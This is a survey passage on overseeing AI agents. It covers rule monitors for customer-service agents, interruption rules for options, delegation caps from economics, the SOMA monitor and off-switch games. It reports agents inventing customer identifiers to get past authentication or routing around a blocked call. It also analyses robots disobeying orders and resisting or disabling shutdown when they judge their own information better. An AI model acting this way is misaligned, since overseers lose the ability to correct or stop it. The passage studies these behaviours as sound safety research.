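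Kamath and colleagues found that a strict limit didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. This is encouraging, but they count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the policy, so preventing violations itself raises that number.

A refusal can also leave an agent stuck. Suppose an airline agent cancels a customer's old booking and then learns that it may not make the new one. This can happen when each call is checked only on its own. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the agent write a plan before it acts. A verifier looks for steps that would break a rule and for points where the plan could get stuck, and sends faulty plans back for repair. A monitor still checks every call during the run. If it blocks one, the agent can look for another route in the plan.

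Across 207 tasks and four models, Soteria broke none of its formal rules, while the best earlier method reached at most 93% compliance. Its success rates were 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best alternative for each combination of model and benchmark. The perfect compliance follows from the design, because the monitor blocks exactly the calls that would break the rules used for scoring. People checked the machine-written rules clause by clause, and whether the rules capture the airline's policy depends on that check.

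Simple rules can work well in such a setting too. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the agent's own model turned an airline's policy into 16 rules about what the agent must not change. Without the rules, the agent made at least one change outside the reference solution in 54 of 100 conversations. With them, none of its changes broke a rule, and when the 49 correct changes were replayed in order, the rules blocked none of them. However, the figure of 54 can include mistakes that break no rule, such as booking the wrong seat, so it isn't directly comparable with the absence of rule violations.

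Other results are less favourable. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested its own enforcement checks on tau2-bench, which also supplied airline tasks for Soteria, and found no significant effect. Agents can also look for a way round a refusal. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites tests in which agents invented customer identifiers to get past authentication, or found another unsafe route after a monitor had blocked the direct one. A rule that only requires an authentication call before any data access would miss invented identifiers. Agent-C's rule for opening orders also requires the identified customer to own the order, which makes this trick harder.

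Rules also transfer badly to new areas and new models. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) tested AgentSpec rules in areas they weren't written for, where they caught almost nothing. A list of permitted targets based on one model's normal behaviour blocked 50% to 90% of harmless workplace-chat runs when two other models did the work. A list of everything an agent may do therefore has to allow for how the agent normally works, as well as for its mistakes. The paper promotes a rival monitor, but Progent's results point the same way.

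### Agents on the open internet

Customer service suits these methods unusually well. The agent has a fixed set of tools, the company has a written policy, and the monitor can query the database. As a last resort, the agent can pass the customer to a person. By contrast, an agent arranging a holiday on the open internet may have no adequate model, no precise rule and no safe fallback.

A shield needs a model of what each action can do. Engineers know how fast a car can accelerate, but they don't know what every button on every website does. "Continue" may open another page or place an order. If the shield assumed the worst, it would have to block almost every button, and if it assumed the best, it would let the order through. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that the possible failures of language agents are open-ended, so nobody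 can list them all in advance.

Someone also has to state the rule precisely enough for a program to check, which is easy for "spend no more than $200" but not for "choose a hotel my parents would like". *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used three basic AgentSpec rules, which covered deleting files, sending out data and accessing system files. But it was studying other kinds of failure, in which each step can look ordinary, such as an agent gradually rewriting its own goal or doing plausible but unnecessary work.

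The fallback is sometimes easier for an agent than for a vehicle. An agent comparing hotels can stop, which an aircraft in flight can't. But an agent that stops after buying a non-refundable flight and before booking a room leaves the customer with nowhere to stay. Halting Knight's router would likewise have left the firm with the shares it had already bought by mistake. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting methods like Simplex to language agents as an open question.

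Designers can restore some of these conditions by limiting what the agent can affect. If the agent works in a sandbox with saved copies of every file, the overseer can recover from mistakes made inside it, so only actions that reach outside the sandbox need approval.

Payments are harder, because once the agent has given a website a card number, no supervisor on the user's side can prevent the charges. In Ramadge and Wonham's terms, handing over the number is the last controllable event, so the supervisor has to act then. It could require approval or provide a card that the bank limits to $200. The limit holds whatever the website does, so nobody needs a model of the website. But the limit won't stop the agent from spending $180 on a hotel in the wrong town. An overseer can catch that only by comparing the booking with what the user wanted, often from incomplete evidence.

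## When should an overseer advise, interrupt or take over?

An overseer with no exact rule to enforce has to estimate whether the executor will do better by carrying on or changing course. A hotel booking in the wrong town is easier to correct before the agent pays, but an overseer that acts on weak evidence may disrupt a booking that was going well. An overseer could follow a precise rule if it knew the exact value of both courses, but few overseers can calculate those values exactly.

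### Stopping a behaviour early

In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999), Sutton, Precup and Singh described an overseer that chooses among ready-made behaviours lasting many steps, which they called options. An option specifies the situations in which it can start, how it picks each action, and how likely it is to end in each situation. For example, the option "open the door" can start when a door is present. The robot reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option ends when the door is open. The overseer picks an option, the executor runs it, and then the overseer picks again.

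In the basic version, the overseer waits for each option to end. It could instead compare two numbers at every step. $Q(s,o)$ is the total reward it expects if the executor finishes option $o$ from the current situation $s$, and $V(s)$ is what it expects if it chooses afresh now. It interrupts whenever

$$Q(s,o) < V(s)$$

Sutton and colleagues proved that this never lowers the expected total from any starting point, and that it raises the total wherever an interruption has some chance of happening. This is the interruption theorem, and the reasoning goes like this:

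1. Compare a robot that never interrupts with one that interrupts the first time the rule applies and then goes back to finishing every option. The two behave identically until that moment.
2. From then on, the second robot expects $V(s)$, which is more than the $Q(s,o)$ it would have got by continuing.
3. The second robot is now following the original plan from a new position, so the same comparison shows that another interruption would help again. Repeating the argument leads to a robot that interrupts every time the rule applies.

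In one example, a simulated robot crosses an open area with seven landmarks, and each option heads straight for one of them. The best route that finishes every option takes 600 steps. With interruptions, the robot turns towards the next landmark as soon as that is quicker, and arrives in 474 steps. The shortest possible route takes 425. The overseer had already calculated the values to plan the route, so the improvement required almost no extra computation. In a second example, the options move a weight first to a halfway point and then to its destination. Interrupting the first option means the weight no longer has to stop halfway, which cuts the journey from over 200 steps to 121.

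The theorem applies to agents that aim for a high total reward, where later rewards may count for less. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends the interruption rule to agents that aim for a high average reward per step.

### When the overseer's estimates are wrong

The theorem assumes that the overseer knows both values exactly and that switching carries no penalty. Suppose a delivery robot's current route is one minute quicker than the alternative, but the robot estimates the difference at each check with a random error whose standard deviation is one minute. It then has a 16% chance of wrongly favouring the alternative at any single check. If it checks 20 times on the way and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one needless switch is 97%. Under the theorem's assumptions, checking more often can never hurt, but here it makes a needless switch more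 likely.

A margin prevents most of these switches. If the robot changes route only when the alternative looks at least two minutes quicker, the chance of a needless switch over 20 checks falls to about 3%. But the margin delays useful switches. If the alternative really becomes one minute quicker, the robot takes 6.3 checks on average to switch, compared with 1.2 without the margin.

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, reached the same rule with a model that penalizes each switch between options by a fixed amount, because choosing takes computation. Running an option carries no extra penalty, so the overseer should interrupt only if the expected gain exceeds the switching penalty. Harb and colleagues note that the same margin can also allow for errors in the estimated values. Eslami and Yu's hysteresis, which keeps a late overseer from reversing its own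 corrections, is also a margin of this kind.

A margin can help even when the values are exact. Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor (2014), in *Time-Regularized Interrupting Options*, showed that applying the interruption rule repeatedly leads to the best result that early stopping can achieve. However, the options tend to get shorter each time, which makes the overseer choose more often and slows planning. Mankowitz and colleagues therefore required a minimum gain before an option could become shorter. Applying the same margin to making options longer again could have caused the system to alternate between two sets of options forever. Their method avoids this but guarantees only a local optimum.

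A fixed margin is hard to set because its effect depends on the size of the rewards. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) replaces it with a learned cost for abandoning an option. The cost equals how much better that option is than the best alternative, and it falls to zero once another option is as good. The paper compares several methods on a simulated grid of four connected rooms, with ten training runs each. With no switching cost, options lasted 1.5 steps on average and a journey took 26.6 steps. A method with a larger penalty for ending an option early made options last 27.3 steps, but journeys lengthened to 68.7. With the learned cost, which encourages persistence only when an option is worth continuing, options lasted 3.0 steps and journeys took 19.1.

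In another test by Ammoura and colleagues, learners steered a ball round obstacles, and the goal moved after 250 rounds of training. Over the next ten rounds, the learner with a fixed switching cost reached the new goal 18% of the time, and the one with a learned cost 52%. Results varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 38 and 27 percentage points. The learned cost comes from the same estimates it is meant to steady, so an error that makes a worse option look better also sets the target for the cost to zero, just when a margin would have helped. Learning the cost gradually smooths out some of this noise.

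### Managers that set goals and then wait

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993), the overseer is a manager that sets a task for the worker below it and rewards or punishes the result. The manager leaves the method to the worker and doesn't interrupt. The worker may itself manage another worker, and only the lowest level acts in the world.

Their test was a maze divided into quarters, with each quarter divided again. At most levels, a manager could order the worker below to move to a neighbouring area or to search for the goal where it was. The manager regained control only when the agent entered a new area at the manager's own scale. Dayan and Hinton relied on two principles:

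- Reward hiding: the worker earns its reward for carrying out the order, whether or not the order was sensible. If the manager sends it east and it finds the goal in the west, it gets nothing.
- Information hiding: the worker doesn't know why it has to go east, and the manager two levels up doesn't know which orders it received.

Reward hiding lets workers learn to get around the maze before any manager has learned where to send them. In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal system was slower than an ordinary learner at first, because many early moves didn't carry out any useful order, but it later found the goal much faster. It was also much faster after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, because the workers could already reach every area and only the managers had to learn a new destination. Dayan and Hinton advise caution about the comparison because they had made little effort to tune the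 settings.

A worker that isn't told the reasons for a command can't catch some mistakes. Suppose a manager tells a travel agent program to book a room in Springfield, but not that the room is for a wedding. The program can't detect that the wedding is in a different Springfield, and a manager that waits for the booking to finish won't detect it in time either. Dayan and Hinton concede that a worker could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager if it knew the larger task. They consider the manager's coarse view of the maze a more serious problem, because details missing from that view may determine what happens next and make the task impossible to learn.

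*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets et al., 2017) later applied the idea to neural networks, with a Manager that sets abstract goals at a slower pace than the Worker acts. Setting a goal and waiting works best when tasks are short and mistakes do little harm. On longer or riskier tasks, the overseer needs to watch the work as it happens.

### SOMA: a reminder before a takeover

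*SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested an overseer that gives advice first and takes over only if the advice doesn't work. Unlike in the usual setup, the monitor is fast and the reasoning model it watches is slow. The reasoning models were Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B (R1 below), which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. The monitor was Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and a statement about it, then returns the probability that the statement is true. Developers had mostly used such models as gates before the reasoning began.

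SOMA monitors a reasoning model for two problems. The first is overthinking, where the model has found an answer but keeps rechecking it without naming a specific doubt. The second occurs with unanswerable questions, when the model detects that something is missing but still tries to answer. Jev checks only whether the text shows either behaviour, not whether the answer is right.

1. The reasoning model writes 256 tokens, carries on to the next line break, and pauses.
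2. Jev reads the question, up to about 2,000 tokens of the latest reasoning and the statement, and returns a probability $p$.
3. SOMA converts $p$ into log-odds and adds the result to a running score $S$, which can't fall below zero:

$$S \leftarrow \max\left\{0,\; S + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right\}$$

4. The first time $S$ rises above zero, SOMA inserts a short reminder into the reasoning and resets $S$ to zero. The reminder suggests a possible problem and leaves the model to judge.
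5. If $S$ then reaches a threshold, SOMA takes over. If $S$ falls back to zero first, the episode ends, and the next rise brings a new reminder.

A probability of 0.5 adds nothing, 0.9 adds 2.2 and 0.1 subtracts 2.2, so a confident judgement counts for more than a doubtful one. The reset means that a takeover depends on what the model does after the reminder. In this invented run, Jev returns 0.7, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9:

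| Pause | Probability | Log-odds | Score after the pause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | +0.85 | 0.85, reset to 0 | Reminder |
| 2 | 0.8 | +1.39 | 1.39 | None |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.41 | 0.98 | None |
| 4 | 0.9 | +2.20 | 3.18 | Takeover if the threshold is 3, none if it is 4 |

For unanswerable questions, Qian and colleagues used a threshold of 3 with R1 and 4 with Qwen3-8B. With a threshold of 4, the model in this run would have at least 256 more tokens to change course, and a further score of 0.7 would then trigger the takeover.

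When SOMA takes over, it ends the model's reasoning and determines the kind of answer. If the model is overthinking, SOMA makes it write its final answer at once. If the question is unanswerable, SOMA inserts a refusal and the model supplies only the reason.

In one run, Qwen3-8B had to divide 2 + 4 + 6 + … + 34 by 3 + 6 + 9 + …, a sum with no last term. Without SOMA, its output immediately identified the missing last term, but the model then assumed an end point and gave an answer after 6,148 tokens. With SOMA, a first score of 0.63 triggered a reminder. The model kept searching for an implied end point, and scores of 0.85, 0.88 and 0.94 triggered the takeover. The model then refused the question, after 1,392 tokens in total.

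### What SOMA gained and lost

On overthinking, SOMA cut the average number of tokens by 36% for Qwen3-8B and 16% for R1, without lowering average accuracy. The results for each set of questions were mixed:

| Questions | Qwen3-8B accuracy (%) | Tokens | R1 accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (1,319) | 95.2 → 95.5 | −42% | 91.2 → 90.8 | −25% |
| MATH-500 (500) | 96.2 → 94.8 | −46% | 90.8 → 90.4 | −20% |
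| AIME (60) | 66.7 → 73.3 | −29% | 36.7 → 45.0 | −1% |
| AMC 2023 (40) | 95.0 → 90.0 | −37% | 87.5 → 92.5 | −24% |
| GPQA-Diamond (198) | 56.6 → 60.1 | −17% | 36.9 → 41.4 | −5% |
| Average by question | 91.0 → 91.3 | −36% | 84.4 → 84.8 | −16% |

Accuracy fell in four of the ten comparisons, and the largest fall, on AMC 2023, was two questions. Qian and colleagues sampled each question only once, and these models' answers vary between attempts, so the gains are as uncertain as the losses. R1's improvement on AIME is five questions out of 60, which chance could easily explain, and it came with almost no reduction in tokens. The token savings are more convincing than the accuracy gains, but they exclude Jev's own work, and Qian and colleagues didn't measure how long the runs took.

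SOMA had a larger effect on unanswerable questions. Qwen3-8B refused 87.2% of them, up from 70.5%, and R1 refused 59.4%, up from 38.2%. Both models also refused more questions that did have answers. Qwen3-8B's false refusals rose from 2.4% to 8.0%, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 88.7% to 84.9%. With an earlier method, which trains a detector on each model's internal activity, Qwen3-8B refused almost as many unanswerable questions (86.5%) and made fewer false refusals (5.0%). R1 refused more unanswerable questions with that method (67.6%) than with SOMA. SOMA's main advantage is that it needs neither training nor access to the model's internals.

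When the two interventions were tested separately on part of the data, reminders did little for unanswerable questions. Reminders alone raised Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on these questions from 72% to 74% and lowered R1's from 36% to 32%. Takeovers alone gave results close to those of the full system. Reminders were more useful against overthinking. On Qwen3-8B, reminders alone saved 16% of tokens, takeovers alone saved 22%, and the full system saved 42%. However, takeovers alone were 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the full system.

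Some takeovers came slightly too early. In one task, R1 had to find the eighth term of a sequence and mistakenly got 81/625 instead of 243/625. It began to check its work, which Jev correctly classified as rechecking without a stated doubt. The score reached 1.73, above that task's threshold of 1.5, so SOMA took over and made the wrong answer final. When allowed to continue, R1 found the inconsistency almost immediately, and Jev's next probability was 0.19. A threshold of 2 would have prevented this mistake.

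Waiting for more evidence doesn't help if every piece of evidence has the same flaw. In another run, Qwen3-8B correctly found a factor of a polynomial but repeatedly questioned whether the problem should have listed some options. After the reminder, Jev returned five probabilities between 0.66 and 0.72. Their combined score reached 4.15, and SOMA imposed a false refusal. That score would mean odds of about 63 to 1 if the five judgements were independent, but they weren't, because each reading covered much of the same text. Jev also correctly detected that the model was expressing doubts, but it wasn't judging whether they were justified, so more readings wouldn't have shown that they were groundless.

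Qian and colleagues reduced this kind of error by doubling the interval between readings to 512 tokens. With the same thresholds, Qwen3-8B's false refusals fell from 10% to 6% on the smaller set of questions, but its correct refusals also fell, from 92% to 88%.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

A false alarm is an intervention when the executor was doing well, and a miss is a failure to intervene when it wasn't. Suppose a reviewer suspects that a coding agent has misunderstood a bug. The table gives invented losses in minutes, compared with an undisturbed run by an agent that understood the bug. If the agent has misunderstood, a reminder corrects it one time in three, which reduces the average loss from 30 minutes to 20.

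| Response | Loss if the agent is wrong | Loss if the agent is right | Best when the chance that it is wrong is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | 0 | Below 5% |
| Remind it | 20 | 0.5 | 5% to 47% |
| Pause it and investigate | 15 | 5 | 47% to 67% |
| Take over | 10 | 15 | Above 67% |

The last column comes from comparing each response with the next stronger one. If $p$ is the chance that the agent is wrong, the stronger response is better when

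$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{\text{extra loss if the agent is right}}{\text{loss avoided if the agent is wrong}}$$

For a reminder instead of doing nothing, the right-hand side is 0.5 divided by 10, so a 5% suspicion is enough. Taking over instead of pausing adds 10 minutes if the agent is right and saves 5 if it is wrong, so the odds that it is wrong have to be better than 2 to 1. The more time a mistaken intervention wastes, the more evidence the reviewer needs. If a needless takeover wasted 45 minutes because she didn't know the code, she would need to be 89% sure the agent was wrong.

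The reviewer needs less evidence to intervene when missing a problem would do more damage. Suppose the misunderstanding would wipe a database, so that doing nothing would lose 3,000 minutes and a reminder would still lose 2,000 on average. If a pause would prevent the damage, the reviewer should pause the agent even when the chance of a misunderstanding is just over 0.2%. SOFAI made a similar comparison when choosing between its two solvers, but it weighed the expected gain against computing time.

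SOMA sends a reminder once Jev's estimated probability of the behaviour exceeds 50%. That threshold is high for a message of a few tokens, unless reminders rarely work. By the table's figures, 50% would be the right threshold for a reminder that worked only one time in 60.

For takeovers, Qian and colleagues set the threshold by trial. They tried 12 thresholds on 200 practice questions for each task and model, and found which ones turned the fewest right answers into wrong ones. Among those they chose the lowest, because it acts soonest:

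| Task and model | Threshold | Takeovers | Wrong answers put right | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overthinking, Qwen3-8B | 0.25 | 161 | 3 | 1 |
| Overthinking, R1 | 1.5 | 70 | 3 | 2 |
| Unanswerable, Qwen3-8B | 4 | 30 | 18 | 3 |
| Unanswerable, R1 | 3 | 38 | 31 | 1 |

The thresholds fit the general rule. Stopping a model early when it already has the right answer usually does no harm, so SOMA could do it on slight evidence. Forcing a refusal on an answerable question always produces an error, and the thresholds for refusals were higher. But this procedure counts only the answers that interventions make wrong. It gives no direct weight to misses, so it would choose the same threshold however much harm an invented answer could do.

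The balance also depends on how often trouble occurs. Half of Qian and colleagues' test questions in the second task were unanswerable, a far higher share than most users would ask. If Qwen3-8B's test results carried over to a service where only 5% of questions are unanswerable, SOMA would add about 8 correct refusals and lose about 36 correct answers per 1,000 questions. If both kinds of error are equally bad, SOMA does more good than harm for Qwen3-8B only when at least 19% of questions are unanswerable. For R1, which lost fewer correct answers, the threshold is about 7%.

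If an invented answer is five times as bad as a lost correct one, as it might be for a question about a drug dose, the same service would do slightly better with SOMA. The service's operator therefore can't choose a threshold from the monitor's accuracy alone. A threshold that suits a test set full of trick questions may be too low for ordinary users, even with the same monitor and reasoning model.

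## How much should be left to an executor that knows more?

A coding agent that has just read forty files has information about a program that its reviewer lacks. But its goals may differ slightly from hers, for example because its training rewarded passing tests more than readable code. She wastes the agent's information if she makes every decision herself, but if she leaves them all to the agent, they will serve its goals instead of hers.

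Economists call this the delegation problem. Bengt Holmström described it in the late 1970s for a manager and a better-informed employee. The manager can't base the employee's pay on each decision, so she can only choose which decisions to allow.

### Freedom up to a cap

Suppose an executor rents servers for a large test run. The right number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the executor can work it out. The executor always prefers 20 more than the right number, because its designers rewarded it for finishing quickly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the right action is $\theta$ and the executor prefers $\theta + b$, with $b = 0.2$. The overseer's loss from an action $a$ is $(a-\theta)^2$, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

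If the overseer decides alone, her best choice is 0.5, and her average loss is 1/12, or 0.083. If the executor decides, the loss is always $0.2^2$, or 0.040. If it may choose freely up to a cap $c$, it picks $\theta + b$ or the cap, whichever is lower, and the average loss is

$$L(c) = (c-b)\,b^2 + \int_{c-b}^{1}(c-\theta)^2\,d\theta = (c-b)\,b^2 + \frac{b^3+(1-c)^3}{3}$$

The term $(c-b)\,b^2$ covers the cases where the executor gets its preferred number, and the rest covers those where the cap stops it. The slope of $L$ is $b^2-(1-c)^2$, which is zero at $c = 1-b$. The best cap is therefore 0.8, or 80 servers, and the loss falls to 0.029.

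The cap limits the executor whenever the right number is above 60. The executor then rents 80, which is the average of the right numbers in that range, so across those cases it no longer overspends on average. When the right number is below 60, it still rents 20 too many.

The overseer could instead ask the executor for the right number and then decide herself. But the executor would exaggerate, and she would discount its answer. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that only vague messages are credible in this situation. In this example, the executor can credibly reveal only whether the right number is above or below 10, and the loss is 0.061. Wouter Dessein concluded in 2002 that delegating is better than asking unless the bias is large compared with the overseer's uncertainty.

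These are the average losses for executors with different biases:

| Rule | No bias | Wants 20 more | Wants 40 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer decides alone | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Overseer asks, then decides | 0 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Executor decides | 0 | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Executor decides, up to 80 servers | 0.003 | 0.029 | 0.088 |

An overseer rarely knows the executor's exact bias. A cap of 80 does almost no harm if the executor is unbiased. If the executor is biased upward by 40, the cap keeps the loss close to what it would be if the overseer decided alone, while giving the executor full freedom nearly doubles that loss.

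In this model, the executor should have some freedom only if the range of possible right answers is more than twice its bias. Suppose the overseer takes a quick look at the job and learns that the right number of servers is between 40 and 80. The range is now exactly twice the bias, so she does best to order 60 herself, with a loss of 0.013.

### When a cap is the wrong rule

Holmström's example makes a cap better than any other fixed set of permitted actions. It assumes that all states are equally likely, that the loss is the squared error and that the bias is constant. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found more general conditions under which the best permitted set is an unbroken range, and showed that they hold when the two sides' aims are similar enough. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates one of their conditions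 using a quantity called the backward bias:

$$T(\theta) = G(\theta)\left(a_E(\theta) - \mathbb{E}[a_O(z)\mid z\le\theta]\right)$$

$G(\theta)$ is the probability that the state is at most $\theta$, $a_E(\theta)$ is the executor's preferred action in state $\theta$, and the last term is the overseer's preferred action averaged over all states up to $\theta$. If $T$ curves upwards throughout, the best rule allows either a single action or an unbroken range of actions. For the servers, $T$ is $\theta^2/2 + 0.2\,\theta$, which curves upwards throughout, so the best rule takes this form.

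A cap can fail when the right answers fall into separate groups. In an example from Jia's *Random Cap* (2026), restated here in servers, the right number is 40 or 90 with equal probability, and the executor wants 10 more than the right number. If the overseer permits only 40 or 90, the executor picks the right one each time, because 40 is the closer option when it wants 50 and 90 is the closer option when it wants 100, whereas the best cap loses 0.005.

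Jia also considers an overseer who knows the average right action but not how likely each action is to be right. The overseer gets the best worst-case guarantee by drawing a cap at random and announcing it before the executor chooses. Any fixed cap does badly for some set of probabilities, and the random draw gives some protection against all of them. If she knew the probabilities, a random cap would be no better than the best fixed one.

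Many executors make several decisions at once, and *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) analyses a case with two. Suppose the executor rents servers for two jobs and, for each, wants at least 50 more than the overseer would choose. Separate caps would leave it no useful freedom, and the combined loss would be 0.167. A joint budget of 100 servers halves that loss because it limits the total, and the executor divides the servers well since it has no reason to favour either job. With smaller biases, a simple joint budget is no longer optimal and the best rule is more complicated.

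All these rules require the overseer to keep her word. If the executor rents 50 servers, she can infer that the right number is 30 and will be tempted to cut the order. But if the executor expects cuts, it will order more, and she will again have to discount exaggerated requests. Alonso and Matouschek's earlier *Relational Delegation* (2004) studies a principal who can't commit to a rule but deals with a long series of agents. A cap is again optimal when the agents' biases are small. Software makes commitment easier, because the overseer can build the limit into a payment card or a server account.

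In 1997, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A reviewer who approves nearly everything because she can't follow the code has only formal authority. Aghion and Tirole also argued that employees gather more information when their manager is less likely to overrule them. This reason to delegate may not apply to software, since a coding agent doesn't usually read fewer files because someone might veto its next command.

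### The off-switch game

The delegation problem assumes that the executor has aims of its own. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues instead studied a robot designed to serve a person's aims without knowing exactly what they are. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act immediately without consulting the person. It can announce its plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a payoff of 0.

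Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average. If she always judges correctly, waiting is worth 7, because she allows the good action and prevents the bad one. If she errs at rate $e$ and the delay costs $c$, which the original game leaves out, waiting is worth

$$0.7\,(1-e)\times 10 - 0.3\,e\times 10 - c = 7 - 10e - c$$

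The robot should therefore defer when $10e + c$ is below 3. With a delay penalty of $c = 1$, it should defer to someone who errs 10% of the time but not to someone who errs 25% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always judges correctly and delay does no harm, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the action might be either good or bad for her. The robot learns about what she wants from her decision, and this information can only help it.

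With equal stakes and no delay, the robot should defer only if the person is wrong less often than the robot would be. For example, a robot that is 95% sure its action is good should defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time. If the bad outcome is −100 instead of −10, acting at once is worth −23, so a robot that doesn't defer should switch itself off. Deferring is then better than switching off only if $37e + c$ is below 7, so even without delay the person's error rate must be below 19%.

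People also tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting $\pi(U)$, the chance that the person allows an action worth $U$, rise smoothly with $U$. If the robot's estimate of $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

$C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The $\sigma^2$ term is large when the robot is uncertain and her choices respond strongly to the action's true value. The other term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. In one of the paper's examples, a driverless car takes a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

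In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so a designer can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. When the robot had more actions to choose from, each increase in its incentive to wait made it lose more value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

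### Obeying a fallible person

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the single decision to a series. In each round, the person gives an order and the robot chooses whether to follow it. She knows what she values but sometimes orders the wrong thing, and the robot infers her values from all her orders so far. If she has ordered quiet hotels nine times and then orders a room above a nightclub, the robot can treat the tenth order as a mistake.

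Milli and colleagues proved that, with a correct model of the person, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys. Always obeying is optimal only if the person never errs. In their simulations, the robot disobeyed more as it learned, until it followed only her best orders. The more erratic the person was, the more the robot could eventually gain by disobeying. But those gains also took longer to reach, because her orders were weaker evidence of what she valued.

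These results depend on the robot's model of the person. Suppose a booking agent considers only price and rating, and there are three hotels: one at $100 with 3 stars, one at $150 with 3.5 and one at $200 with 4. The user orders the $150 one because it is next to the hospital where she has an appointment. No weighting of price and rating makes that hotel better than both of the others, so the agent treats the order as a mistake, no matter how often she repeats it.

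In the simulations, robots whose models lacked features that mattered to the person obeyed too little, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

They also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks each time whether a model fitted to that order alone would have chosen the same action. If the model often fails this check, the robot keeps obeying. The hospital booking would count against the agent's model. The safeguard improved the results of robots whose models had missing features without making the others worse, but it can detect only gaps that affect the early orders.

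A wrong model also weakens the off-switch argument. Suppose the robot puts the chance of harm at 1% when it is really 30%. It then defers only if $10e + c$ is below 0.1, so it bypasses a person who errs 10% of the time. It expects to gain 9.8 by acting but would gain only 4 on average. Waiting for her, with no delay, would have been worth 6. Ryan Carey argued in 2018 that such programming errors can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. He suggested looking for guarantees that depend on something smaller, such as one verified module. The backup controller in Simplex is closer to this than a robot whose obedience depends on its own reasoning.

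The robot can also stop deferring when the model is right. Once it has learned all it can from the person, her decision gives it no new information, so it gains nothing by waiting for it. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another way to learn what she wants might disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself.

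*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a robot and a person with different information. It found that private information can lead even a robot with the right aims to resist shutdown, as Overman and Bayati (2025) report in *The Oversight Game*. For example, the coding agent has a reason to bypass its reviewer if she would veto a harmless deletion. Overman and Bayati also describe a 2025 proposal by Nayebi that doesn't rely on uncertainty. It ranks the agent's aims in strict order, so if accepting correction ranks above the task, no gain on the task can justify resisting correction.

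### Learning when to ask

In Overman and Bayati's model, the agent chooses at each step whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust it or oversee. The human can change the action only if the agent asks and she is overseeing. She can't stop an agent that acts without asking, because the model is meant for cases where forced intervention is impractical or too expensive.

Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, the human doesn't lose if the agent gains by acting instead of asking. The first condition is that a single function measures what each side gains or loses by changing its own strategy. The second is that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. Giving both sides the same reward meets both conditions, but it makes the result almost automatic, because any gain for the agent is then a gain for the human.

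The economists' problem arises when the two sides' rewards differ. If each side's private interests are worth at most $\kappa$ per step, Overman and Bayati show that the human can lose at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. This equals losing $4\kappa$ at every future step, so the bound allows considerable harm from a long-running agent.

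They tested the model with two fine-tuned copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and one as the human. The scenarios involved tools such as email, smart locks and trading accounts, and the user's instructions left out something important. One user, for example, asked for a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying what to buy or how much. On 30 scenarios that the models hadn't trained on, the results were:

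| | Risky steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| "Human" oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

The models learned when to involve each other, which is encouraging. But Overman and Bayati designed the scenarios so that the result was always safe when one model asked and the other oversaw at a risky step, which amounts to setting $e$ to zero in the off-switch game. The training also penalised harm at the risky steps, whereas a real agent may not get clear feedback about which steps were dangerous.

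A simpler test used a less capable overseer. A simulated agent had to cross a grid where lava blocked its usual route. When it asked for help, the overseer chose a random move that avoided the lava, without knowing the goal. The pair still learned to reach the goal without touching lava, but with interventions at about 28% of steps. An overseer can therefore help an executor that is better at the task, provided she recognises danger and a clumsy correction does little harm.

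### Matching authority to the task

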